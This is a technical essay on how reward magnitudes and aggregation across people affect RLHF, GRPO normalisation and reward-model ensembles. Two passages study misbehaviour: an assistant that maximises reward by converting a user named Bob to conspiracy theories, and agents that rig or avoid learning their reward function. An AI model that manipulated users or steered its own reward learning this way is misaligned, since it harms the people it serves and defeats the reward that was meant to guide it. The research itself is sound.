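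About 200 answers in each condition would be enough to tell the three patterns apart. The first would show that the noise-based scale is valid for flaws of this size, and the second would rule it out. The theory behind Xing's model predicts the third, in which people's mistakes carry information about importance, but a developer can extract it only after measuring how visible each difference is. The developer could measure visibility by paying a separate group to find the differences and recording how often they succeed.

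## Adding up the rewards of different people

A preference dataset usually combines many people's choices, and training fits a single reward function to all of those choices. Even if each person's error rate reflected how much they cared, the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

Economists debated whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's long before machine learning. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's, because a person's choices reveal only how they compare their own options. Many economists then tried to do without such comparisons. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting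 one person dictate every result. John Harsanyi thought that people can compare satisfactions by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. His theorem of 1955 supports adding people's utilities but does not determine how much weight each person should get. Most recent work on RLHF with disagreeing users takes the equally weighted average as its goal, and *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi to defend that choice.

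### When the majority and the average disagree

Suppose everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=10$, and people differ about answers A and B.

| Group | A's lead in utility | How often they pick A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | +0.3 | 95.3% |
| 40% of people | −0.9 | 0.01% |
| Everyone, on average | −0.18 | 57.2% |

A wins 57% of comparisons, but choosing A lowers average utility by 0.18. A reward model fitted to these choices would put A ahead by 0.03.

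This happens because the choice curve is steep near a tie and almost flat for large gaps. When one answer leads by 0.3 for a person, that person already picks it 95% of the time. Tripling the lead adds less than 5 percentage points, so the second group's strong preference counts for little more than the first group's moderate one. If the curve were a straight line, the win rate would always fall on the same side of 50% as the average lead. People who make more mistakes stay on the straighter part of the curve. With $\beta=1$, A would win only 46% of comparisons, so most comparisons would favour the right answer.

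Collecting one answer each from more people does not help. If everyone preferred A by 0.03, A would also win 57% of comparisons. The two populations produce identical data, but choosing A is better in one and worse in the other.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a quantity from the study of voting. The distortion of a method is

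$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest average utility available}}{\text{average utility of what the method chooses}}$$

with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the method can end up with a fifth of the utility it could have had. Suppose the first group in the example values A at 0.3 and B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 0.9. The averages are 0.18 and 0.36, so a method that picks A is off by a factor of 2. The ratio depends on where zero is. If every utility were 0.1 higher, the factor would be 1.6, although nobody's preferences would have changed.

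They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when each person makes one comparison and there are many options. For large $\beta$ this is about $\beta/2$. Their proof uses a population like the following one, again with $\beta=10$. One special option is worth 1 to 4.8% of people, who value everything else at 0. To the other 95.2%, the special option is worth 0 and everything else is worth 0.01. Every pair of options then splits 50–50, so the data are coin flips and contain no trace of which option is special. Yet its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other option.

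The factor of five comes from how the choice probability depends on the difference in utility. Near a tie, the probability rises at a rate of $\beta/4$ per point of utility, or 2.5 at $\beta=10$. A preference of a full point raises it by only about 0.5 in total. A weak preference can therefore count five times as much per point as a strong one.

| Method | No limit on change | Limit on change from the original model |
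|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

(The approximations are for large $\beta$. The limit is a cap on how far the policy may drift, which Gölz and colleagues show to be equivalent to the usual penalty weighted by $\lambda$.)

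These worst cases are less severe for realistic values of $\beta$. If a person picks their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the best guarantee is a distortion of 2.34, or at least 43% of the achievable utility. The result also improves on older voting theory, in which voters make no mistakes and the guaranteed distortion grows with the number of options. Here the guarantee depends only on $\beta$.

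### Why RLHF does worse

With unlimited data, a reward model fitted to a mixed population ranks options by their Borda score, the share of its comparisons that each option wins. This share depends on how often the option faced each opponent, so the ranking can change even if nobody's preferences do. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated rewards for different groups of respondents from 1,519 questions in Pew surveys. On 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared as an opponent could alter the Borda ranking, and on 136 it could alter the top answer.

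Borda scores can also favour an option that nobody likes much. In one example, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average value, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others, but with $\beta=1$ it wins just over half its comparisons with each of them.

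Losses can be much larger when there is a limit on how far the policy can move. The table adapts a construction by Gölz and colleagues to $\beta=10$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 9,998 people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 2 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Wins per 10,000 comparisons with C | 2.2 | 2.5 | – |

C is the best option, but suppose the original model almost never produces it and the limit keeps it rare. Training can then only shift probability between A and B. If C appears in the comparison data 100,000 times as often as either of them, the learned rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how each does against C. B does slightly better because two people like it very much, so RLHF moves towards B and gets about a five-hundredth of A's average utility. This requires comparison data very different from the original model's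 output. When the two match, nobody has shown whether the loss can grow exponentially.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward function. It looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. That rule is based on a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and a player's payoff is the margin by which voters prefer their option to the other player's. The rule picks options with the probabilities an optimal player would use.

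If one option beats every other, the optimal player always names it. Suppose instead that A beats B 60–40, B beats C 70–30 and C beats A 80–20. The optimal player then names A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against an opponent who names C, for example, the player loses 0.6 points when naming A and gains 0.4 when naming B, which averages to zero because the player names A a third of the time and B half the time.

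If the policy may change only by a limited amount, both players must stay within that limit. The Nash policy at least ties with the permitted policy that has the highest average utility, because that policy is one of its possible opponents. A point of utility can count at most about $\beta/2$ times as much in one place as in another, so a policy that ties has at least about $2/\beta$ of the best policy's average utility. RLHF lacks this guarantee because its Borda scores measure success against whatever responses were in the data.

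The guarantee limits the loss without removing it. With only two options, Nash learning picks whichever wins more often, so in the 60–40 example it also picks A.

### Assuming that tastes are symmetric

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting how people may differ. They show that standard reward learning gives people less weight the more decided they are. When the differences between paired options follow a normal distribution, the learned reward is a weighted average of people's tastes. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their probability of choosing a given option from a pair. A 50/50 choice has a variance of 0.25, while one that goes the same way 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01. Their model puts no upper limit on utility, so the loss in utility is also unbounded. If 70% of people prefer A by 1 point and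 30% prefer B by 100, A is still chosen in 51% of comparisons with $\beta=1$.

Their alternative, the sign estimator, picks the reward function that correctly predicts the winner of the most comparisons, whatever the margin. It recovers the order of average utilities if tastes are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every person who likes an option more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Two options with equal average utility then split the votes evenly, and if one has a higher average, it wins a majority. The method recovers the direction of the average reward function but not its size.

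The 60–40 example violates the symmetry assumption. The average lead is −0.18, so the larger group is 0.48 above it and the smaller group is 0.72 below. The sign estimator picks A, the majority's choice. Economists' models of choice often assume symmetry, but the assumption fails when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else, which is also when averages and majorities are most likely to give different results.

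Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot response over another, for 43,834 pairs. The angle between the learned reward and the true average fell from 63° with standard training to 41°, which is still large, and the share of pairs they ranked differently fell from about 12% to 8%. The simulated people's tastes were not constructed to be symmetric, so the method tolerates some asymmetry.

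### Asking the same person again

Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish populations that look the same after one answer per person. In the 60–40 example, 54% of people would pick A both times, compared with 33% if everyone preferred A by 0.03. Shirali and colleagues use how often people repeat their answer to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people, then correct direct preference optimisation for the bend in the choice curve. The correction is approximate and works best when people's reward gaps don't differ much.

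They also give an exact method for when someone from each type of user judges every pair. Consider only the cases where all of them agree. The chance that everyone picks A is the product of their individual chances, and likewise for B, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick A})}{P(\text{all pick B})}=\prod_u e^{\beta\Delta_u}=\exp\Big(\beta\sum_u\Delta_u\Big)$$

where $\Delta_u$ is A's lead for type $u$. The odds among unanimous verdicts therefore reveal the sum of the leads, which is what the developer wants. But unanimity can be rare. Five people in the proportions of the example, three for A and two for B, would agree about once in 9,400 attempts. They would almost always agree on B, the right answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and finds the best one must discard every case with disagreement. A developer who wants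 to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type and average them.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person must judge the same pair of chatbots on the same task to rank chatbots by average utility. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between any two averages. The obvious method uses each person's answers to estimate one chatbot's lead over the other for that person, caps the estimate at 1 because no true lead can be larger, and averages over people. The number of repeats this method needs grows as $1/\Delta^2$ because of the cap. When a person's true lead is 1, errors can lower the estimate but never raise it, and averaging over more people does not remove this bias.

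Their better estimators start from a way of writing the log-odds as a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $p^k$ is the chance that a person picks A in each of their first $k$ answers, which the developer can observe without knowing $p$. Someone who picks A three times and then B gets a score of $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\approx1.83$, or a lead of 0.18 with $\beta=10$. If people could answer forever, the average of these scores would be exactly right. With $d$ answers, of which $W$ are for A, a steadier estimate is

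$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W-H_{d-W}\big),\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

If A is chosen ten times out of ten, the estimated lead is 0.29, whereas the usual formula gives infinity. On average, this estimate equals the first $d$ terms of the sum. The missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of repeats only needs to grow as $\log(1/\Delta)$.

Another version avoids most of the questions by setting the number for each person at random before they start. Later terms get more weight to make up for the people who never reached them. If one person in eight gets a third question, the third term is multiplied by eight. The average number of questions per person then stays constant however small $\Delta$ is. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24.

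Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth. With $d$ answers per person, we can learn only the averages of $p, p^2,\dots,p^d$ across the population. Two populations can have the same values for all of these averages and still have average leads of opposite sign, just as the two populations in the first example had the same average of $p$.

The logarithm leaves out a constant that depends heavily on $\beta$. Their lower bound implies that each extra answer eventually reduces the worst-case error by only about 18% with $\beta=4.6$ and 1.3% with $\beta=10$. In the 60–40 example, the estimator based on $H_n$ would on average favour A until each person had judged the pair about 50 times, because large gaps are hard to measure from choices.

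The answers also have to be independent. A person who sees the same two responses again will probably remember their verdict and repeat it, so 50 answers would contain no more information than one. Existing data are far from meeting either requirement. For example, a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### One β for everyone

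Gölz et al. and Aiyer and Shao both assume that everyone has the same $\beta$ and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. They thereby stipulate how utilities compare between people, because a shared $\beta$ converts everyone's log-odds into utility at the same rate.

Suppose the 40% who prefer B are in fact three times as careful as everyone else. Their choices, which fit a lead of 0.9 with $\beta=10$, fit a lead of 0.3 with $\beta=30$ equally well. The average lead for A is then

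$$0.6\times0.3-0.4\times0.3=+0.06$$

and A is the better answer after all. No number of repeats can distinguish the two cases. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 doesn't help either, since both leads are within the limit. It only stops any one person from counting for more than a full point.

The tests of these methods rest on the same assumption. Aouad and colleagues calculated each simulated person's true utilities from their choice probabilities, so the "true average" already assumes that people who choose more consistently care more. Equal reliability is harder to defend across people than across hypotheses about one person, because people can differ widely in their sensitivity to the same difference, as they did in the angle judgements that Xing analysed.

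Without a shared $\beta$, a developer could use a normalisation rule such as min–max, which in the example would pick A, the majority's choice, by 0.6 to 0.4. Shirali and colleagues prove that when choices determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, a weighted sum is the only rule that ranks responses consistently. They favour equal weights but call the choice of weights a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

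### One person at different times

A developer may be adding up the rewards of earlier and later versions of the same person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order her some. The assistant has to weigh her earlier preferences against her later ones. Harsanyi considered changing tastes in 1953, and his account of welfare assumed that a person's judgements before and after a change are comparable.

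In another example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which would leave him as he is or return him to his original views.

| Reward per step according to | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the assistant maximises total reward and lets Bob judge each step by the views he holds at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 in the first step and 100 in each of the next two, for a total of 100, so the assistant converts him into a believer. If we divide the believer's rewards by 10, conversion earns only 10 per step after the first. This is no more than doing nothing earns, so the assistant would never recover the initial loss and leaves Bob alone. Bob's choices between gambles, before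 or after conversion, would not show which set of numbers is right.

The multiplier causes a bigger problem when an assistant can change its user than when a system adds up the rewards of separate people. A person with large numbers gets extra weight in a sum, but the sum gives the system no reason to create such people. The assistant does have a reason to turn its user into whichever version of them reports the largest rewards.

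Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Using only the person's initial reward function can lock in views they would have outgrown. Using only the final one lets the assistant manipulate them, provided they end up pleased. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a weighted average over a person's past, present and future selves, but this again requires someone to choose the weights. One objective allows the assistant to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. This needs no common scale, but in Bob's case it means the assistant does nothing.

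Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but it can seem wrong in another case with the same table of rewards. Carroll and colleagues replace the conspiracy theories with nudges from an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired on her sofa and doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana but the earlier Bob. A developer who agrees is relying on a judgement, not contained in the rewards, about which changes in a person are legitimate.

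## Where magnitudes change what an AI does

The dispute about scale hardly matters when it concerns only an overall multiplier on a single reward function, because a developer can offset the multiplier by changing one setting in the training procedure. No such setting can correct a scale that varies between prompts or between the reward models in a mixture, so in those cases the choice of scale can change what the AI does.

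### How a KL penalty turns scores into probabilities

For a prompt $x$ and an original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the usual RLHF objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\lambda\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier $c$, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

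$$r(x,y)-\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\Big)+c=0$$

and therefore

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that control theorists had derived the result by 2007 and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

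The reward and $\lambda$ enter only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt multiplies the numerators and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the per-prompt constants that comparisons leave open drop out. With two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels as well:

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\lambda}$$

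Suppose the original model gives a correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, and the correct answer's reward is 2 points higher. With $\lambda=1$, the trained model gives the correct answer 65% of the time. Doubling the rewards or halving $\lambda$ raises this to 93%.

If a developer tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that works best, the overall scale of the reward makes no difference. But a value tuned for one reward model may be wrong for another with larger gaps. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when $\lambda$ is too small and the network cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, training tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs.

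### Why one λ cannot correct two scales

In the earlier example, the medical answers scored 2 and 5, and the poems scored 7 and 8. Assuming the original model is equally likely to produce either response to each prompt, the table shows how often the trained model gives the better one and how tripling the poems' scores changes that.

| Gap between medical answers | Gap between poems | λ | Better medical answer | Better poem |
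|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 99.99% | 95% |

After the tripling, no value of $\lambda$ restores the first row, because $\lambda$ changes both prompts together.

Training penalizes every change to the policy, and changes that help on one prompt can hurt on another, as they did in Whitfill and Slocum's training run. The sizes of the reward gaps between responses therefore determine which improvements outweigh the penalty and the harm to other prompts. If there were no penalty and the network could treat every prompt separately, the best policy would give the highest-reward response each time, and the sizes of the gaps would not matter.

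### Dividing by the spread within a group

Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Subtracting the mean harmlessly removes the prompt's constant, but dividing by the standard deviation also removes the prompt's multiplier. If two medical answers differ by 100 points in reward and two spellings of another answer differ by 0.2, both pairs get advantages of 0.71 and −0.71.

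Dividing by a given spread has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by it. The medical prompt therefore gets a penalty 500 times as strong as the spelling prompt's, which exactly cancels its larger gap. This applies the narrow form of the variance rule, which treats each prompt as a separate decision.

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation depends only on the pass rate $p$, the share of right answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$. A small improvement then has weight

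$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. The hardest and easiest problems therefore count five times as much as middling ones. A 2025 variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and weights all improvements equally. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, DeepSeek's V3.2 model does the same.

### Does the division discard useful information?

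The case against dividing is strongest for learned rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each score as a true value plus noise. On this view, if the responses to a prompt are almost equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and dividing enlarges it until it counts as much as a real difference on another prompt. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 real user prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

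Other work fits this account. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound that grows as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that not dividing by the standard deviation helped when rewards were tightly clustered, as on easy problems, and made little difference when they were spread out.

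The division can also override a trade-off the developer chose. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that earn a small bonus for predicting what they will observe next. When every attempt at a task fails, the main reward is identical across attempts, so the bonus supplies most of the variation. The division then scales the bonus up to full size, however small a coefficient the developer gave it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), the division pushes models towards overconfidence when they predict the outcomes of chance events. Without the division, the updates are approximately unbiased.

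Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards as a way of choosing step sizes. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the curvature of the objective for each prompt is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. Training can safely take larger steps where the curvature is low, and the division roughly achieves this. Their proof of faster convergence assumes that updates for different prompts do not interfere. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing separately for each prompt beat both no division and division by one number for all prompts. At seven billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found no clear difference in short runs with a one-billion-parameter model.

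These results conflict less than they seem to. Ge and colleagues study tasks where every right answer is worth one point, so the spread of a prompt's rewards reflects how often the model succeeds, not how much success matters. In those tasks, dividing by that spread loses no information about importance and may speed up training. A reward model fitted to people's choices could contain that information, and the division would erase it. But the gains that Li and colleagues found could come entirely from reducing noise. None of these experiments tested whether larger gaps corresponded to improvements that users cared about more.

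### Mixing reward models

When a developer averages several reward models, the one whose scores vary most has the most influence on the average. If two models give independent scores with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the average has a correlation of 0.10 with the first model's scores and 0.995 with the second's.

Asking for scores in the same range does not prevent this. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RewardVerse*, asked general-purpose models to rate generated videos from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.203 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.5 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. In a plain average of the two, a change of one standard deviation in Gemini's rating would move the result more than seven times as far as a change of one standard deviation in Qwen's.

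Tang and colleagues call scores that bunch in a narrow band or shift with the wording of the request "scalar drift". Giving the models a written rubric brought the two standard deviations to 0.275 and 1.158, which reduced the imbalance to about four to one. Calculating an expected rating from the probabilities Qwen gave each number, instead of using the number it wrote, also helped. With that method, the rubric raised Qwen's standard deviation from 0.258 to 0.471. Tang and colleagues then train their scorer to match the gaps between human ratings, which gives it a definite scale, although the steps on a rating scale need not be equal in value.

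Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in scale. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models, some on plain choices and others on "soft" targets, such as an 80% chance that the first response is better. The soft-target models were within a percentage point of the plain-choice models' accuracy, but their average gap between two responses' rewards was 78–93% as large. The gaps depended partly on which pairs received which targets. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, shuffling the same targets among similar pairs reduced the average gap from 90% to 82% of the plain-choice models' gap.

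Lin and colleagues tested whether soft targets made models less sensitive to superficial edits, such as changes in length or formatting. A model whose scores have all shrunk will react less to every edit, so they needed to allow for scale. For each model, they calculated a constant by dividing its average absolute gap by the reference model's. They then multiplied the reference's scores by this constant before comparing the two models on new prompts. With one combination of targets and training objective, the model still reacted less than the rescaled reference to both kinds of edit. A developer could use the same constants to equalise reward models before averaging them. That would assume that the average gap should be the same under every model, which is a convention much like the mean-difference rule.

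### Rescaling, multiplying and setting conditions

Normalising rewards before adding them can give a different result from normalising their sum. Liu and colleagues consider two right-or-wrong rewards, which GRPO adds before dividing by the standard deviation. If one response meets neither criterion and a second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of ±0.71 in both cases. Their method divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by up to 6.3 percentage points over GRPO.

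However, dividing the rewards separately also erases the relative sizes that the developer gave them. In one task used by Liu and colleagues, a reward for correctness ran from −3 to 3 and a reward for format was either 0 or 1. After the division, both have the same spread in any group where both vary. The developer can restore a priority by adding weights, but Liu and colleagues found that models often pursued the easier reward whatever the weights were. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one passed a threshold worked better, and this resembles a lexicographic order.

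*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the original information by dividing each reward by a constant fixed before training. The paper trains models to produce text in a required format, using one reward for how likely the output is given the input and another for how well the input can be recovered from the output. Each constant is the reward's average standard deviation within a group of responses, measured on 100 inputs. This gives the two rewards similar spreads overall, but either can still vary more on one input than on another. Training on the mixture always improved the model, while training on one reward alone sometimes made it worse.

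Li and colleagues multiply a quality score by a diversity score instead of adding them, so they don't need the multiplier. Changing the units of either score scales every product by the same factor, which $\lambda$ can absorb. But the product depends on where the zero of the quality score lies. Suppose two responses have qualities of 2 and 1 and diversities of 0.5 and 1, so both products are 1. Adding 10 to both quality scores changes the products to 6 and 11. Bradley–Terry training leaves that constant undetermined, so the method's comparison of responses depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

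### What sigmoids and calibration can fix

A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model, converts any gap into a number between 0 and 1 and so limits the influence of each reward model. Suppose two models score A 2 points above B, and a third scores B 10 points above A. The average of the raw gaps favours B by 2 points. After the sigmoid, the models' probabilities for A are 0.88, 0.88 and almost 0, which average 0.59, so A wins. But the sigmoid also makes gaps of 10 and 100 practically identical, so it favours the wrong response if the third model's large gap reflects a dangerous error in A and not just an inflated scale.

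Calibration compares gaps with a record of which response was really better. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations, using a language model to classify each user's reaction into one of four levels, from rejection to satisfaction. They then fitted

$$\text{confidence}=\sigma(a\cdot\text{gap}+b)$$

to half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. The confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, against 8.81 for an existing reward model. Their model was also better than several Bradley–Terry reward models at separating satisfactory from unsatisfactory responses across 948 different conversations, which requires scores that are comparable between prompts.

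The fitted $a$ converts each model's gaps into a shared unit, the log-odds of having picked the better response. This is a sensible unit for deciding which response is better, but it doesn't measure how much better. A well-calibrated model might assign a 99% probability that a response with a spelling mistake is worse than the alternative, but only 60% for a response with a dangerous dose, even though the dose matters more.

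The members of an ensemble share a unit from the start if they all predict the probability of the same event. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), each member predicts the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the data support a member that predicted 0.75 and count heavily against one that predicted 0.075. No comparable test could distinguish $R_2$ from $10R_2$ without an assumption about the person's reliability.

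Qiao and colleagues train a network to give more weight to members whose predictions fit such data. They then shift weight towards lower predictions, because the model solving the problem may be weaker than the one that produced the training data. Each member's new weight is proportional to its old weight times $\exp(-r/\tau)$, where $r$ is its prediction. With equal initial weights, predictions of 0.9 and 0.3, and $\tau=0.5$, the combined estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.44. This step compares magnitudes across hypotheses, which is valid because both numbers are probabilities of the same event.

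### One policy for users with different scales

Poddar, Wan and colleagues encountered the problem in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) while training one policy to serve many users. Their method compresses a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, $z$, that describes the user's tastes. A reward model then scores each state $s$ for that user as $r(s,z)$. The policy also receives $z$, so it can act differently for each user.

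The learned rewards had vastly different scales for different users. Poddar and colleagues attribute this to comparisons containing no information about scale. Their example is two reward functions that score a pair of states 100 and 50, or 50 and 0. These differ only by an added constant, and the gap between two rewards can be estimated from noisy answers if $\beta$ is known. But when a user's answers are perfectly consistent, the training loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so their final size depends on details such as how long training runs.

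Since the policy knows whom it is serving, users do not compete over a single action as they would in a sum of rewards. They do share one network, and the differences in scale made it harder to train. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the raw rewards with preference probabilities:

$$r'(s,z)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[P(s\text{ over }s'\mid z)\big]$$

The new reward for a state $s$ is the chance that the user would prefer $s$ to another state drawn from the data, so it lies between 0 and 1 for every user. The new rewards improved the trained policies in simulated tasks, including guiding an agent through a maze to each user's favourite location.

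The replacement is a Borda score computed separately for each user, so it depends on which alternatives the data contain. It also narrows the gap between the rewards of a passionate user and a mildly interested one, since no one's reward can exceed 1. That is acceptable when the policy is trained to serve each user well. If the policy had to choose one action for all of them, limiting everyone's rewards to the same range would be a decision about whose preferences count.

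### Steering towards the larger numbers

The assistant that could convert Bob to conspiracy theories had an incentive to create the version of him with the largest rewards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar incentive in agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Such an agent can gain by steering the learning process towards whichever reward function lets it obtain larger rewards.

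In one example, a child will adopt the career recommended by the first parent they ask. The banker reward function $R_B$ can yield 10 points, and the doctor reward function $R_D$ can yield 1. Whether the child can steer the result depends on how the parents would answer.

| How the parents would answer | Expected reward function after asking the mother | After asking the father | Type of learning |
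|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with equal chances | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only discovering facts about its environment. Formally, for a history $h$ of actions and observations and possible environments $\mu$, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ such that

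$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second row of the table shows that an unriggable process can be influenceable. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the career depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the world settles it in advance. But the child cannot predict which choice leads to which career.

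Now suppose the child knows that the parents disagree, as in the third row, and that asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. Asking her yields $10-1=9$ points and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother, even though this is worse under both reward functions. If we divide $R_B$ by 20, asking the mother yields $0.5-1=-0.5$, so the child asks the father. This change of units affects whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor, although it would not change how either one behaves.

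An agent can also avoid learning which reward function is correct. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other, where the agent could ask either parent which career to pursue. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent asked neither. It kept weighting the two careers equally and went for the money, which was worth 4.9 points by its own calculation but −0.1 under the correct reward function.

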